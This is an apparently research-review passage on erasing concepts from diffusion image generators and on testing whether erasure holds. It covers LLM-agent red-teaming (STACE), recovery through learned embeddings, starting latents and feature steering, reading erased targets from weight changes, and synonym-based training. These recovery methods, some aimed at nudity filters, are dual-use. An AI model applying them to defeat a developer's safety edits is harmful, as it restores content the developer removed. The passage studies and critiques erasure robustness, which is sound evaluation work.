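Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested what happens when someone erases a broad category and then asks for a member of it. They arranged 79 everyday objects into 11 groups, such as vehicles, animals and food. They combined each object with three sizes, three colours and three materials, so the prompts for "car" ranged from "car" to "small red wooden car". This produced 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total, with four images per prompt.

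They erased each group's name with six methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, and prompted the edited models for the group's members. CLIP then assigned each picture to one of the groups. The table shows how often CLIP assigned a picture to the erased group, for seven of the 11 groups.

| Erased group | No erasure | Lowest of six methods | Highest of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6% | 95.4% |
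| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9% | 93.8% |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4% | 81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4% | 62.2% |

After "vehicle" was erased, the models drew cars, buses and bicycles almost as reliably as before. In seven of the 11 groups, the rate stayed above 80% with every method. (The paper's text gives eight, but three methods fell just below 80% for electronic goods.) The erasures did suppress the category's own name. In one example, all six methods removed "food", but the prompt "large pizza" still produced a pizza.

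Saha and colleagues also erased single objects and tested the erasure with prompts that added combinations of attributes to the object's name. Erasure carried over much better in this test. CLIP found the object in 92.7% of the unedited model's pictures and in 23.1% to 34.4% after erasure, depending on the method. Three judge models gave similar figures, so the result isn't peculiar to CLIP. Recognition rose as the prompt moved further from the bare name, and several models that no longer drew a bird for "bird" still drew one for "red bird".

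This difference fits the account of embeddings. "Red car" contains the erased word and probably has an embedding close to that of "car", so the edit affects it strongly. "Car" and "vehicle" appear in different captions, and an edit to "vehicle" can leave "car" almost untouched.

More complete lists of wordings can help in both testing and training. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), for example, trains on varied prompts instead of a single keyword.

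### Agents that search for failing prompts

A tester could adapt the prompts to what the erased model draws instead of writing a longer list in advance. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents STACE, a system that automates this and divides the work among several language model agents, each with a particular task.

One agent proposes a way to make the erased model draw the concept. It receives a precise statement of the task, a starting idea, summaries of relevant research papers and a written record of previous attempts, but not the pictures from those attempts. A critic agent assesses whether the proposal is new, feasible and detailed enough, and the first agent revises it, normally through two rounds of criticism. Another agent then writes code to carry out the proposal in ten variations, for example with ten different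 prompts, and fixes the code if it fails.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B checks the resulting pictures for most concepts, and NudeNet checks them for nudity. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is a larger version of the judge model that George and colleagues use, and its detections count only if it reports at least 80% confidence. The agents then receive a summary of the method and its result and start again. Ten iterations give 100 pictures per concept.

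Xue and colleagues used ESD to erase one of ten concepts from each model, then compared the agents with other tests on those models. The other tests included a fixed set by Lu and colleagues and a list of related expressions written by a language model, such as "Disneyland mouse mascot" for Mickey Mouse. The figures show the share of 100 pictures in which the detector found the concept.

| Erased concept | Agents | Fixed set of tests | Related expressions |
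|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 80% | 91% | 94% |
| Bird | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| Dog | 60% | 87% | 90% |
| Andy Warhol | 40% | 25% | 9% |
| Pablo Picasso | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| Van Gogh | 90% | 57% | 32% |
| Mickey Mouse | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Superman | 17% | 12% | 1% |
| Nudity | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Violence | 20% | 27% | 28% |
| Average | 51.1% | 40.8% | 37.5% |

On average, the agents found the concept in about ten percentage points more pictures than the fixed set did. They were most useful for artists and characters, where related expressions rarely worked. For airplanes and dogs, simple rewording was enough, and the agents did worse than either alternative.

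The ten points reflect more than missed wordings, because Lu and colleagues' set includes tests that alter the generation process instead of the prompt, and the agents can also write code for such tests. The agents lead the best alternative, a program that optimises prompts automatically, by only about two points. This lead is based on the 48.9% average of the program's ten results, not the 45.9% average that Xue and colleagues print.

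The agents' result for Van Gogh, in which the detector flagged 90% of the pictures, is also hard to reconcile with a separate table in the paper. In that table, for the same kind of erased model, only 70% of the proposals produced even one picture that the detector flagged. If both figures came from the same run, the detector could have flagged at most 70% of the pictures. They may come from different runs, in which case the results vary considerably between runs.

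That other measure, the share of proposals with at least one success in ten pictures, averaged 68% across the ten concepts for the standard ESD models, 39% after longer ESD training and 34% for MACE. It can overstate the agents' success because a single false alarm counts as a success. A detector with a specificity of 98% would flag at least one of ten harmless pictures about 18% of the time. The criticism rounds seem to help only a little, since the average without them was 63%.

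In ten iterations, the agents never recovered Superman after erasure with MACE or Mickey Mouse after erasure with UCE. This is better evidence of removal than the failure of a list of names, because the agents could change their approach after each attempt, but it covers only 100 planned pictures and the approaches the agents tried.

### Does erasing "dog" include huskies?

These results also depend on what the erasure was supposed to remove. Suppose a model that has unlearned "dog" draws a dog for 5 of 100 prompts that say "dog" and for 90 of 100 that say "husky". If huskies belong to the erased concept, the erasure failed on 47.5% of the 200 prompts. If they don't, it failed on 5% of the "dog" prompts, and the 90 huskies are evidence that the model kept a concept it was supposed to keep.

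Moon and colleagues point out that "concept" has no standard definition, and researchers differ on what a concept includes. Saha and colleagues count everything below a concept in their hierarchy as part of it, so erasing "vehicle" must remove every car, bus and bicycle. Wu and colleagues likewise present the loss of huskies and *Starry Night* as successes of DoCo. *GrOCE* (2025) illustrates the erasure of "monster" with prompts for a mummy, a zombie, the Hydra and the Chimera.

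Other work also specifies which concepts must survive. *CRCE* requires that erasing "apple" also remove Granny Smith and Golden Delicious but keep pears and bananas, and that erasing "horse" remove ponies but keep mules. Amara and colleagues require guppies and koi to survive the erasure of "goldfish", and Moon and colleagues count it as a mistake if erasing Mickey Mouse also removes Minnie.

There is a strong case for including subtypes when the aim is to stop a model from producing something at all. Every husky is a dog, so a model that draws huskies can still draw dogs. If a company had promised a model that couldn't draw dogs, the fact that a customer typed a breed name would be a weak excuse for producing one.

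But a category can contain things that nobody wanted to remove, and completely erasing a broader concept would destroy more useful pictures. Saha and colleagues' "outdoor" group includes stop signs and traffic lights, which someone who asked a developer to erase "outdoor" might be surprised to lose. A mummy can be a monster in a film and an ordinary exhibit in a museum. Moon and colleagues leave objects out of their benchmark partly because concepts such as "car" are often too general to be realistic targets.

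*Starry Night* raises a different problem, because the phrase names a painting but also describes an ordinary night sky. If the request was to remove Van Gogh's style, a picture with his swirls and thick strokes is a residual whatever the prompt said. A plain photograph of stars is not, because the model should still be able to draw a starry night in other styles. A tester can tell the two apart by looking at the picture. Looking doesn't help with a husky, because the disagreement is about whether the request covered huskies, not about what the picture shows.

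For this reason, a single average over all kinds of wording is harder to interpret than Saha and colleagues' separate figures. Almost everyone would agree that a red car is a car, so the 23% to 34% of pictures in which an erased object returned count as failures under almost any definition. The rates of around 90% for vehicles and animals count as failures only if erasing a category is meant to erase all its members.

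## Inputs other than words and traces inside the model

Most of the tests so far use text prompts. But anyone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the text encoder and give the U-Net an embedding directly. They can also choose the starting latent, the compressed noise from which denoising begins, or give the model part of a picture and have it fill in the rest.

These inputs have ordinary uses. People personalise a generator through textual inversion, which fits a new embedding to photographs of, for example, their own dog. Editing programs calculate a starting latent from an existing picture, and photographers use inpainting to fill in masked areas of a photograph. Users can do all of this with a model whose weights are published, but not through a website that accepts only text.

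### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu and colleagues use such inputs to distinguish two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, although the model could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still points towards the concept, but the model now assigns a low probability to pictures of it and draws something similar instead. If a model merely avoids churches, for example, some other input should bring them back, whereas no input should do so if the model has lost them. In that case, the erasure has probably damaged similar concepts too.

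The comparison covered seven methods, tested on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE were also used in earlier tests. RECE edits the weights directly, then repeats the edit against any embeddings that still recover the concept. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on 500 pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains a model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that recover the concept and uses them to erase it.

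The tests fall into four families. The first searches for a prompt or an embedding that brings the concept back. The second supplies visual context, either a picture with a missing region or one that the unedited model has denoised for 5 or 10 of the 50 steps. The third adds extra noise at every step, which moves the denoising off its usual path. The fourth tracks what the model draws instead of the concept as the erasure gets stronger. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. Its last row shows how often the classifier recognised other concepts, which the models should have kept.

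| Test | Gradient ascent | Task vector | STEREO | RECE | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the name | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Optimised prompt | 6.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Learned embedding | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| Picture started by the original model, 5 steps | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
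| The same, 10 steps | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
| Extra noise, best of 24 pictures | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
| Other concepts | 52.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 75.0 |

ESD-x and UCE nearly eliminated the objects from pictures whose prompts named them, but a learned embedding brought them back in about two-thirds of pictures. RECE withstood optimised prompts but failed against learned embeddings and partly finished pictures. STEREO withstood nearly every attack except starting from a picture that the original model had denoised for ten steps. Gradient ascent came closest to removing the concepts, but the resulting models also drew other concepts much less reliably.

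The partly finished pictures don't determine the result by themselves, because the gradient-ascent models also received them and completed them as the erased object in at most 3.2% of cases.

The inpainting results are harder to use because the classifier judged the whole picture, while the mask hid only 225 by 225 pixels of a 512 by 512 picture, or 19%. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of pictures after every method, which is unsurprising when four-fifths of the original was still visible. CLIP scores for the masked area alone are more informative. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task-vector method, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u therefore scored lower than gradient ascent and the task-vector method, although Lu and colleagues class it as avoidance. A task-vector model that resisted learned embeddings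 still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

For each prompt, the noise test generates 24 pictures and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept. If each picture independently had a 1% chance of showing a church, there would be a 21% chance that at least one of the 24 did. The proof sketch accompanying the test assumes that some of the concept survives and concludes only that the probability of drawing it is above zero.

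In the fourth family, gradient ascent and the task-vector method usually produced one replacement for the erased concept, while ESD's replacements varied. The models trained without Van Gogh's work also produced one consistent style when prompted with his name, so consistency is compatible with removal. But consistency alone is weak evidence of removal, because the anchor method replaces Grumpy Cat with ordinary cats by design. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements.

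### Recovery rates by type of input

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, learned embeddings and starting latents on the same erased models. The researchers used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used an object detector to check 150 pictures per setting for the class. When the prompt named the object, the unedited model drew it in 96.1% of pictures.

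| Input | What it requires | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the name | Text access | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | Text access | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | The original model, and a way to submit embeddings | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly altered pictures | As above | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | The edited model's weights | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
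| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | The original model, and a way to submit latents | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from the edited model, empty prompt | The edited model's weights | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Weng and colleagues call the settings that use the original model "black-box", because they don't require the edited weights. But the user must still feed an embedding or a latent into the edited model, which an ordinary prompt box doesn't allow.

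Receler trains against adversarial prompts. In the table, this training protects against new adversarial prompts and against embeddings from the original model, but only partly against embeddings fitted to the edited model and hardly at all against starting latents.

With starting latents, naming the erased object in the prompt can make it less likely to appear. After erasure with UCE, latents from the original model produced the object in 95.2% of pictures with an empty prompt and 34.7% with its name. This drop is expected if the edit acts only when the name is present. But the neutral prompt "image" also lowered the rate, to 58.9%, so part of the drop comes from having any prompt.

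Weng and colleagues also tried latents from a slightly different model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and report that these recover the concept more often than latents from version 1.4. The rate rose for ESD (to 89.9%) and Receler (to 90.5%) but fell for UCE (to 78.1%).

A proposed safeguard called IRECE finds the region of a partly generated image that the attention layers link to the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In tests using latents from the edited model and an empty prompt, it lowered the rate at which the concept reappeared after erasure with ESD from 92.9% to 35.1%. IRECE works during generation and leaves the weights unchanged, so a user who runs the model could switch it off.

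### What a starting latent already contains

The rates for starting latents, though above 90%, are weak evidence that the concepts survived, because of how the latents are made.

The program starts with a picture of, say, an airplane and runs the denoising steps backwards until it reaches a noisy latent. It then runs them forwards again. Let $y_t$ be the picture at step $t$, rescaled to keep the image content at constant strength, and let $\sigma_t$ be the noise level. One step backwards and the matching step forwards are

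$$y_{t+1}=y_t+(\sigma_{t+1}-\sigma_t)\,\epsilon_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_t=y_{t+1}-(\sigma_{t+1}-\sigma_t)\,\epsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\epsilon_t$ and $\epsilon_{t+1}$ are the network's noise estimates at the two steps. If these estimates agree, the second step exactly undoes the first, whether or not they are any good. A network that always estimated zero noise would know nothing about airplanes, yet it would return the airplane perfectly and score 100%.

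Real estimates differ slightly between neighbouring steps, so the reconstruction isn't perfect, but the airplane can come back simply because it was in the input. Weng and colleagues say that the latent preserves information about the concept, but still count the result as evidence that current methods disrupt the link between text and image instead of fully erasing concepts.

When the original model produces the latent, the airplane returns only if the edited model makes similar estimates. The 95.2% for UCE therefore suggests that its edit barely changes the model's behaviour without a prompt, but it doesn't show that the model could draw an airplane from ordinary noise.

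In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a learned embedding for one token has only 768 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the starting latent for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The embedding also has no spatial layout, so it can't record where each wing goes. If adding the embedding produces varied, complete airplanes from ordinary noise, the edited model has probably supplied most of the structure.

### Putting weakened features back

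In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) change the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and leave the prompt and weights unchanged. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They train the dictionary on the original model only, then use it to compare the original model with the edited one.

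Both models receive pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. Each feature then gets the score

$$V=A\,(1-R)$$

$A$ measures how strongly and consistently the feature separates cats from dogs in the original model. $R$ is the share of that difference that remains after erasure, limited to between 0 and 1. A feature therefore scores high if it used to distinguish cats from dogs and no longer does. The audit takes the ten highest-scoring features at each of three places in the network and adds their average cat-minus-dog difference to the edited model's activations while the model draws new scenes. The addition is the same for every prompt and random seed.

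The study covers 13 concepts and six erasure methods, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough usable test cases. A combination counts as recovered if the selected features beat random ones in a statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points. Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the places in the network, and 40 of the 67 combinations were recovered under at least one rule. For objects and nudity, 26 of 28 were recovered, but only 14 of 39 were for styles, characters and logos. After ESD-x, for instance, the detector found bicycles in 100% of test pictures and Van Gogh's style in 12%.

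The controls are this study's main strength. The next table shows average detection rates under the rule that recovered more combinations. All the changes to the edited model are equally large, except in the one-attempt noise test.

| Change to the edited model | Concept detected |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random features | 2% |
| Features for a different concept | 4% |
| Extra noise, one attempt | 4% |
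| Average difference in activations, without the dictionary | 20% |
| Selected features | 40% |

Random features and features for the wrong concept did almost nothing, so the recovery isn't a side effect of disturbing the model. The noise test from Lu and colleagues recovered little when it had one attempt instead of 24. For styles, the simple average difference did better than the selected features (37% against 24%), so a style that the features fail to recover may still be recoverable in another way.

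The detector sometimes counted fragments as the whole object, such as cat fur without a cat. Four of the six methods produced bicycle pictures in which repeated frames replaced the person the prompt asked for, so the 100% result for bicycles after ESD-x overstates the recovery.

Shi and colleagues call the main comparison exploratory because they had seen test results before settling some of the choices. For cats erased with UCE, the detection rate was 76% in that comparison but 15% (7 of 48 pictures) in a new test with everything fixed in advance. Random features gave none of 48 in the new test. The effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than the exploratory result and below the original 20-point requirement. In a sample rated by three people, 10 of 20 pictures showed a recognisable cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. A pilot on the newer generator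 FLUX gave 11 detections in 48 pictures, compared with 8 for random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

The added signal also carries information from the original model. It could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether the edited model kept the concept or built it from the signal. The signal is identical at every position in the picture, so it could provide fur everywhere but couldn't determine where the ears go. The shape of a whole cat in the right scene must therefore come from the edited model's own weights. This makes the human ratings better evidence than the detector's counts that the ability survived.

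### Reading the target from the changed weights

An edit can reveal the concept it was meant to remove, even if the model never draws that concept again. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who has the original weights, the edited weights and a long list of words, but doesn't know what the developer erased. Their method, TRACER, identifies the erased concepts without generating any images.

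The two-number example used earlier shows why this is possible. Erasing "dog" changed the weights by (−1, 0), which lies along the embedding of "dog", (1, 0). In its simplest form, TRACER scores a candidate word by the share of the weight change that lies along its embedding:

$$\phi(c)=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,\tilde{x}_c\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

$\Delta W$ is the edited weights minus the original ones, and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the candidate's embedding scaled to length 1. The denominator is the total size of $\Delta W$. "Dog" scores 1, "husky" scores 0.36, and the description without the name scores 0.

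In a real network, the method combines the changes from many layers and reduces the components that most words share. After choosing the best candidate, it finds the word that explains most of the remaining change. It estimates the number of erased concepts from the point where the leading candidate no longer stands out.

Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER identified every erased concept and nothing else. TRACER was correct for every image model they tested with one or three objects erased. With five objects erased by ESD, it was correct for 94% of models in one table, but another table lists 100% for what appears to be the same setting. When every method was given the number of concepts to look for, TRACER found all the objects in sets of five erased by UCE. Comparing pictures from the two models found only 36.6% of those objects, partly because erasure also changes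 pictures of related concepts.

Their other experiments remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. For example, without updating the scores after each choice, TRACER found only 56.4% of five objects erased by ESD. They don't report testing a model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. This is a serious omission because the stopping rule always returns at least one concept, so TRACER would presumably name an "erased" concept there too. They also excluded people's faces because the erasure methods damaged too much else, although their example of a secret worth protecting is a list of people whose likenesses a company has removed.

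The weight change is a record of the edit, and a perfect erasure could leave an equally clear one, so TRACER's success doesn't show whether the concept survived. It does reveal which concept the developer chose to erase, so someone who wanted to recover that concept would know what to look for.

### From a trace to an ability

Reading a concept from a model's internals is easier than getting the model to draw it. ESD changes only the U-Net, so the text encoder still gives "Van Gogh" the same embedding. A classifier could identify the name from that embedding every time, even if the U-Net retained nothing of Van Gogh's style. Like the post-hoc classifiers that recovered demographic information from tweets, this classifier would show only that the information is present at that point in the network.

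An image is better evidence, but part of what it shows may come from the input or from the optimiser that produced the input. To fit an embedding, the optimiser adjusts it many times against pictures of the concept, and it might assemble a rare object from shapes and textures the model uses for other things. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a different control.

| Possible explanation | Control |
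|---|---|
| The input already contained the concept | Give the same input to a model that never learned it |
| The optimiser built the concept from other material | Run the same search, with the same effort, on a model that never learned it |
| Any disturbance would have worked | Use random changes of equal size, and changes for a different concept |
| One lucky picture among many | Report the rate per picture, and give the comparison the same number of attempts |
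| The detector responded to a fragment | Have people judge both the concept and the scene |
| The weight change would look similar after any training | Test models fine-tuned for harmless purposes |

The first two controls matter most for learned embeddings and starting latents, and none of these studies reports them. The art-free model that Ren and colleagues trained would be a good place to start. Suppose an embedding fitted to Van Gogh's paintings brought back his style in 60% of pictures from an erased model and 50% from the art-free one. The search could then produce most of the apparent recovery without any knowledge of Van Gogh in the model. If the art-free figure were 5% instead, the erased model would almost certainly have retained a good deal of information about his style.

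Some evidence already suggests that the optimiser can't produce just anything. The same embedding search recovered objects in 71.2% of pictures after UCE but in only 0.6% after gradient ascent. But gradient ascent pushes the model away from the concept, so its recovery rate could be lower than that of a model that had never learned the concept.

A search can fail for reasons other than the concept's removal. Lu and colleagues show an example in which extra noise brought back a church after optimised prompts and learned embeddings had both failed. Every search could also fail because the model is so badly damaged that it can hardly draw anything. A tester can rule this out by checking that the same search succeeds for a concept the model was supposed to keep.

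## Covering synonyms and paraphrases

People who use a generator through a website can only change the wording of the prompt, but that is often enough to bring back an erased object. Researchers can try to prevent this by collecting more wordings, and a language model can write dozens in one request. How much these wordings help depends on how researchers use them.

### Three uses for a list of wordings

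| Use of the list | What it controls | Effect of a missing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | The prompts for which training changes the model directly | The model may still draw the concept in response to it |
| Descriptor set | The pictures that a similarity detector counts as showing the concept | The detector may miss pictures that resemble only this description |
| Test prompts | The prompts that researchers check | The concept may come back without anyone noticing |

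Training prompts determine which pictures the model draws during training, and descriptors help the detector recognise the concept in them. A detector with "Van Gogh style" in its descriptor set can recognise his swirls whatever the prompt was, but training penalises only pictures that the model draws for the training prompts. Adding "Starry Night" to those prompts makes the model draw that picture during training, though the penalty still depends on the detector recognising it.

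Using the same list of wordings for training and testing makes an erasure look better than it is. Suppose a language model writes 20 wordings that account for 70% of people's requests for a concept. Researchers use all 20 to train an image model not to draw the concept, and the model then draws it for 2% of prompts with those wordings and 40% of prompts with other wordings. A test on the same list gives 2%, but the rate for real requests is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%.

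Researchers could keep half of the list for testing, to measure how well the erasure carries over to new wordings. But both halves come from the same source, so they miss the same wordings, and a second language model may not supply them. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the three closest synonyms of "nude" according to each of three language models. GPT-4o gave "bare", "naked" and "unclothed". Kimi gave the same three words in a different order, so a researcher who trained on GPT-4o's list and tested on Kimi's would be testing on the training words. Claude 3.5 differed only in giving "undressed" instead of "bare".

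### Varying the sentence around the name

*A Concept is More Than a Word* points out that people can call Barack Obama "the first Black U.S. president" or describe a banana as "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". Its method, Diversified Unlearning, doesn't train on such phrases, however. It keeps the name and varies the rest of the sentence. For example, training matches "Barack Obama waving" to "a man waving", where earlier methods would match "Barack Obama" to "a man". The quantity to minimise, averaged over many contexts $c$, is

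$$\big\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c+c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c+c_a)\big\rVert^2$$

where $c_e$ is the concept's name, $c_a$ is the anchor, and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ and $\epsilon_{\theta}$ are the noise estimates of the edited and original models.

A language model writes the contexts, usually 20 per concept. The program generates several pictures from each prompt and keeps the prompt only if a recognition model consistently finds the concept with high confidence. This usefully discards prompts that don't produce the concept, since they leave nothing to remove in training. But it also discards prompts that produce the concept in a form the recognition model misses, so the training set will contain mostly typical pictures.

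Diversified Unlearning is an add-on to existing methods, and the table shows its effect on five of them when each erased ten celebrities at once. AP protects the concepts most sensitive to the edit, AGE chooses its anchors automatically, and ACE is another recent method. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rated how much each picture resembled the celebrity in the prompt, with ratings converted to a 0–100 scale.

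| Method | Erased celebrities, name only | Erased, varied sentences | Other celebrities, name only | Others, varied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Erasure improved for all five methods, and three of them also preserved other celebrities better. This is probably because "waving" appears on both sides of the training pair, so training is less likely to change how the model draws someone waving.

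UCE needed a different version because it edits the attention weights directly, and when given whole sentences it erased the contexts too. This version mixes a tiny amount of related phrases, such as "an actor", into the name's embedding. It erased Mario slightly less well, raising his resemblance score from 21.8 to 26.6.

Varied sentences helped only a little with prompts that omit the name. With AP, they reduced Mario's score on the whole benchmark by about a third, from 12.7 to 8.6, but on prompts that describe him without naming him, the score fell only from 38.1 to 33.8. They did make the erasure more robust to an attack that adds extra noise during generation, which recovered 14.9 for the ten celebrities, down from 39.6.

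Adding more sentences of the same kind is unlikely to change this. In a test on the actor Henry Cavill, results were stable with 5 to 50 prompts. Moderately detailed prompts worked best, while very detailed ones weakened the erasure. A prompt that describes him jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt is mostly about other things, so his name has less effect on what the model learns to change.

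### Adding synonyms to the training

Training on one extra wording can also affect wordings that nobody listed. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, a layer used the weights 1 and 0.5 to compute how doglike a picture would be, and erasing "dog" set the first weight to 0. Making the result for "husky" 0 as well requires both weights to be 0. The next table adds a wolf, which needs some of the same features.

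| Wording | Embedding | Before erasure | "Dog" erased | "Dog" and "husky" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "husky" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A description without the name | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "wolf" | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

The description disappears although the edit never used it, because its embedding is a combination of the other two. A linear layer that gives 0 for a set of embeddings also gives 0 for every combination of them. The wolf disappears too, because embeddings here have only two numbers, which makes every embedding a combination of the two the edit used. Twenty embeddings of 768 numbers each can cover at most 20 of 768 independent directions, and many descriptions would still lie at least partly outside those directions.

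Fan and colleagues include synonyms in training for Flux, one of the newer generators. Flux's text encoder, T5, is of little use for finding synonyms. The three words with T5 embeddings closest to that of "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". They therefore took synonyms from NLTK, a standard language-processing library, and used GPT-4o to choose unrelated concepts.

At each step, their program takes a prompt with the target word and makes copies that replace it with a synonym or with one of three unrelated concepts. All versions start from the same noise, and the program compares their attention features early in denoising. A contrastive loss, which trains a network by comparing examples, then pulls the features for "nude" towards those for the unrelated concepts and pushes them away from those for "naked". An ordinary contrastive loss would pull synonyms together. (The printed formula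 would do that too if training minimised it, contrary to the description in the text.)

The loss uses "naked" as an example of what "nude" should stop resembling. It doesn't require the output for "naked" to change, so a model could satisfy the loss and still draw a nude person when prompted with "naked". Any improvement on synonyms has to come through weights that both words share.

Including synonyms in the training improved removal. Over 4,703 test prompts, NudeNet detected 605 exposed body parts in images from the original Flux, 251 after training without synonyms, and 182 after the full training. Leaving out the synonyms barely changed general picture quality. When Fan and colleagues left out the unrelated concepts instead, the count was 181 but quality fell, so the unrelated concepts helped preserve quality rather than remove nudity.

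Synonyms still scored worse than names. For ten entities such as soccer, the edited model scored 12.4 on the name and 18.6 on synonyms, where lower means better erasure. MACE scored 13.8 and 19.7, and ESD-x 14.5 and 26.1. The paper calls these figures classification accuracies in per cent, but the model scores only 26.9 on concepts it was supposed to keep, which looks more like a CLIP similarity multiplied by 100. If so, 18.6 doesn't mean that the model drew the entity for 18.6% of the synonyms. The synonym score also measures erasure for new wordings only if the test synonyms differ from those NLTK supplied for training.

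Covering synonyms gave little protection against prompts optimised to recover the concept. ReFlux, an attack designed for generators like Flux, succeeded against the method in 86.2% of cases, compared with 89.0% for an earlier version. The paper says its method has the lowest attack success rates on all benchmarks, but its table shows a lower rate for MACE on this attack (85.3%) and lower rates for ESD-x on two others.

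### Editing the prompt instead of the model

A developer could also avoid the list and remove the concept from each prompt's embedding before generation starts. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, do this without changing any weights. They represent a concept by the difference between two embeddings, such as that of "dog" minus that of an empty prompt. The program measures how closely a new prompt's embedding points in this direction, converts the result into a presence score between 0 and 1, and subtracts the direction in proportion to the score:

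$$e'=e-\hat{\rho}\,(e_{\text{dog}}-e_{\text{empty}}),\qquad \hat{\rho}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\alpha-\beta)/\gamma\big)}$$

Here $e$ is the prompt's embedding, $\alpha$ is its cosine similarity to the direction, $\beta$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ determines how sharply the score rises around that threshold. The subtraction applies to the whole embedding because the text encoder spreads a word's meaning over the rest of the sentence. Editing only the part for "dog" could leave enough information elsewhere for the generator to draw a dog.

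A synonym can trigger the same subtraction even if nobody listed it. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and $\gamma$ is 0.011. A prompt with a similarity of 0.25 gets a score of 0.99, so the program removes almost the full direction. A prompt with a similarity of 0.15 gets a score of 0.01 and goes through nearly unchanged. Whether the subtraction works for a paraphrase depends on whether its similarity is above the threshold.

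Xiong and colleagues assume that a threshold separates nearly all prompts that contain the concept from nearly all that don't. They also require that a small change in the embedding, such as one caused by paraphrasing, change the result only slightly. But a paraphrase can have a very different embedding. In the two-number example, with the empty prompt at (0, 0), "husky" has a similarity of 0.6 to the "dog" direction, while the description without the name has 0. The program would leave that description unchanged, although it produces the same dog.

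An optional visual check can catch wordings that the text score missed. If a detector finds the concept in the generated picture, the program applies a stronger subtraction and generates the picture again. This works only if the detector recognises the concept in the picture.

Erasing several concepts at once also requires care when their names overlap in meaning. Subtracting "gull" and "sparrows" separately would remove the features common to all birds twice, so Xiong and colleagues encode the detected concepts together as one phrase and subtract that. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so someone with a copy of the model could skip the subtraction. It therefore suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers.

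### Averaging over several descriptions

Adding synonyms to a descriptor set can make a detector less sensitive if it averages an image's similarities to the descriptors, as TILDE's training penalty does. Suppose a set contains four quite different phrases for a character, and an image closely matches only one, with similarities of 0.30, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. The average is 0.21, below TILDE's threshold of 0.22 for characters, so the image gets no penalty. A detector that used only the matching phrase, or took the highest similarity, would score the image at 0.30 and penalise it heavily.

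Averaging works better when the phrases are close paraphrases. George and colleagues recommend short references that identify the concept and leave out the scene, and their four phrases for Pikachu all contain his name. A picture that matches one of these will probably match the others too, so averaging barely changes the score. But such a set adds few new ways of recognising him. More varied phrases could help the detector recognise more forms, but only if it doesn't average a strong match to one phrase with weak matches to the others.

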